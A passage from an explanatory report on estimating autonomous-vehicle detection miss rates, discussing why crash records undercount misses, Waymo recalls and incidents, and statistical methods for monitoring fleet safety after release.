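| 2 | 10% | 22.2% | 2.49 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 40% | 24.8% | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 30% | 17.7% | 2.00 | 1.86 |
| 5 | 10% | 12.5% | 2.49 | 2.15 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 2.29 | 2.45 |

After 500 miles without an accident, the estimated risk falls in every set of conditions, but the overall estimate rises by 7% because the fleet spent more time in the most dangerous conditions than expected under the prior. With a single rate for all conditions, the estimate could only have fallen. For missed detections, the conditions might be day, night and rain. A crash-free record collected mostly by day is weak evidence of how safe a service will be if it later expands its night driving.

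### Why crash records undercount misses

Most misses occur when nothing is in danger, so estimating misses from crashes requires dividing the number of crashes by the probability that a miss ends in one, which is seldom known. If all 16 of Waymo's gate and chain collisions resulted from misses, and one miss in five ended in a collision, as in the motorway model by Oboril and colleagues, the fleet would have had 80 misses. With the probability that Popov and colleagues chose for their first hazard model, about one in 9,000, it would have had 144,000. Neither probability was meant for gates, but the wide range shows that a crash count alone is weak evidence of how often a detector misses objects.

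For the same reason, a record without crashes does not by itself put an upper limit on how often a detector misses objects. The detector could be excellent, or it could be poor and have so far missed only objects that were out of the vehicle's way. Crash records are even less informative when a driver supervises the system. If the driver corrects 99 of every 100 dangerous misses, only the remaining one appears in the crash record, and a less attentive driver using the same software would have many more crashes.

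Crash records also miss some crashes. Tesla receives no automatic data if a crash destroys the vehicle's communications equipment, according to a 2026 letter published by Senator Markey's office, so the records may lack some of the most severe cases. The public gets even less information, because the federal records that Hill and Parkinson (2026) describe in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* are so heavily redacted that it is unclear what outsiders can learn from them.

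Dangerous behaviour that ends without a crash is even easier to overlook. After a Waymo vehicle drove past a stopped school bus in 2025, NHTSA inferred from the fleet's mileage that similar incidents had probably happened before. Waymo later reported 12 traffic citations for this behaviour in less than two months, and no collisions, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*.

### Monitoring after release

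According to Waymo's filings, its Field Safety Committee met within a day of the last April freeway incident and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its response to closures. It imposed new restrictions the day after the May incidents. A separate Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June, and Waymo says all its driverless vehicles had new software by 29 June.

Restricting where and when vehicles drive works faster than retraining the software because it reduces their exposure to hazards. On the day of the flood incident, Waymo limited driving at times and places where a fast road was likely to be flooded. The software still responded to water in the same way, but the vehicles were less likely to encounter it. A collision rate measured during such a restriction is a poor guide to the rate after the developer lifts it.

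The committees can act only on events that someone notices. To find misses that had no consequences, a developer needs the methods described for fleet data, such as recording disagreements between sensors or using later frames to check when the system should first have detected an object. Even a moderate number of late detections at close range could reveal a problem long before the first crash.

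Popov proposes estimating each vehicle's accident risk by combining fleet data with the vehicle's own driving record. The fleet data give the accident probability for each set of conditions, since all the vehicles use the same software, and the vehicle's record gives its mix of conditions. In the example above, the vehicle that drove most in the safest conditions would have an estimated 1.9 accidents per 1,000 miles, and one that drove mostly in the two riskiest would have about 2.6. The manufacturer could then warn or restrict only the vehicles whose estimates exceed a limit. It could also estimate the risk in a new city before starting a service there, if the accident probabilities also apply in that city.

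Monitoring also has to establish whether a fix worked. Most of the school-bus incidents reported to NHTSA happened after Waymo finished installing its fix in November 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. NHTSA opened a new inquiry into the fix in November 2026.

The old rate of collisions with gates and chains, roughly one in 3.5 million miles, can be used to estimate how long such a check takes. By the rule of three, the fleet would have to drive about 11 million miles without one of these collisions to show that the rate had fallen at all. At two million miles a week, that would take between five and six weeks. Showing a tenfold improvement would take about a year, and by then the fleet would probably be running different software.
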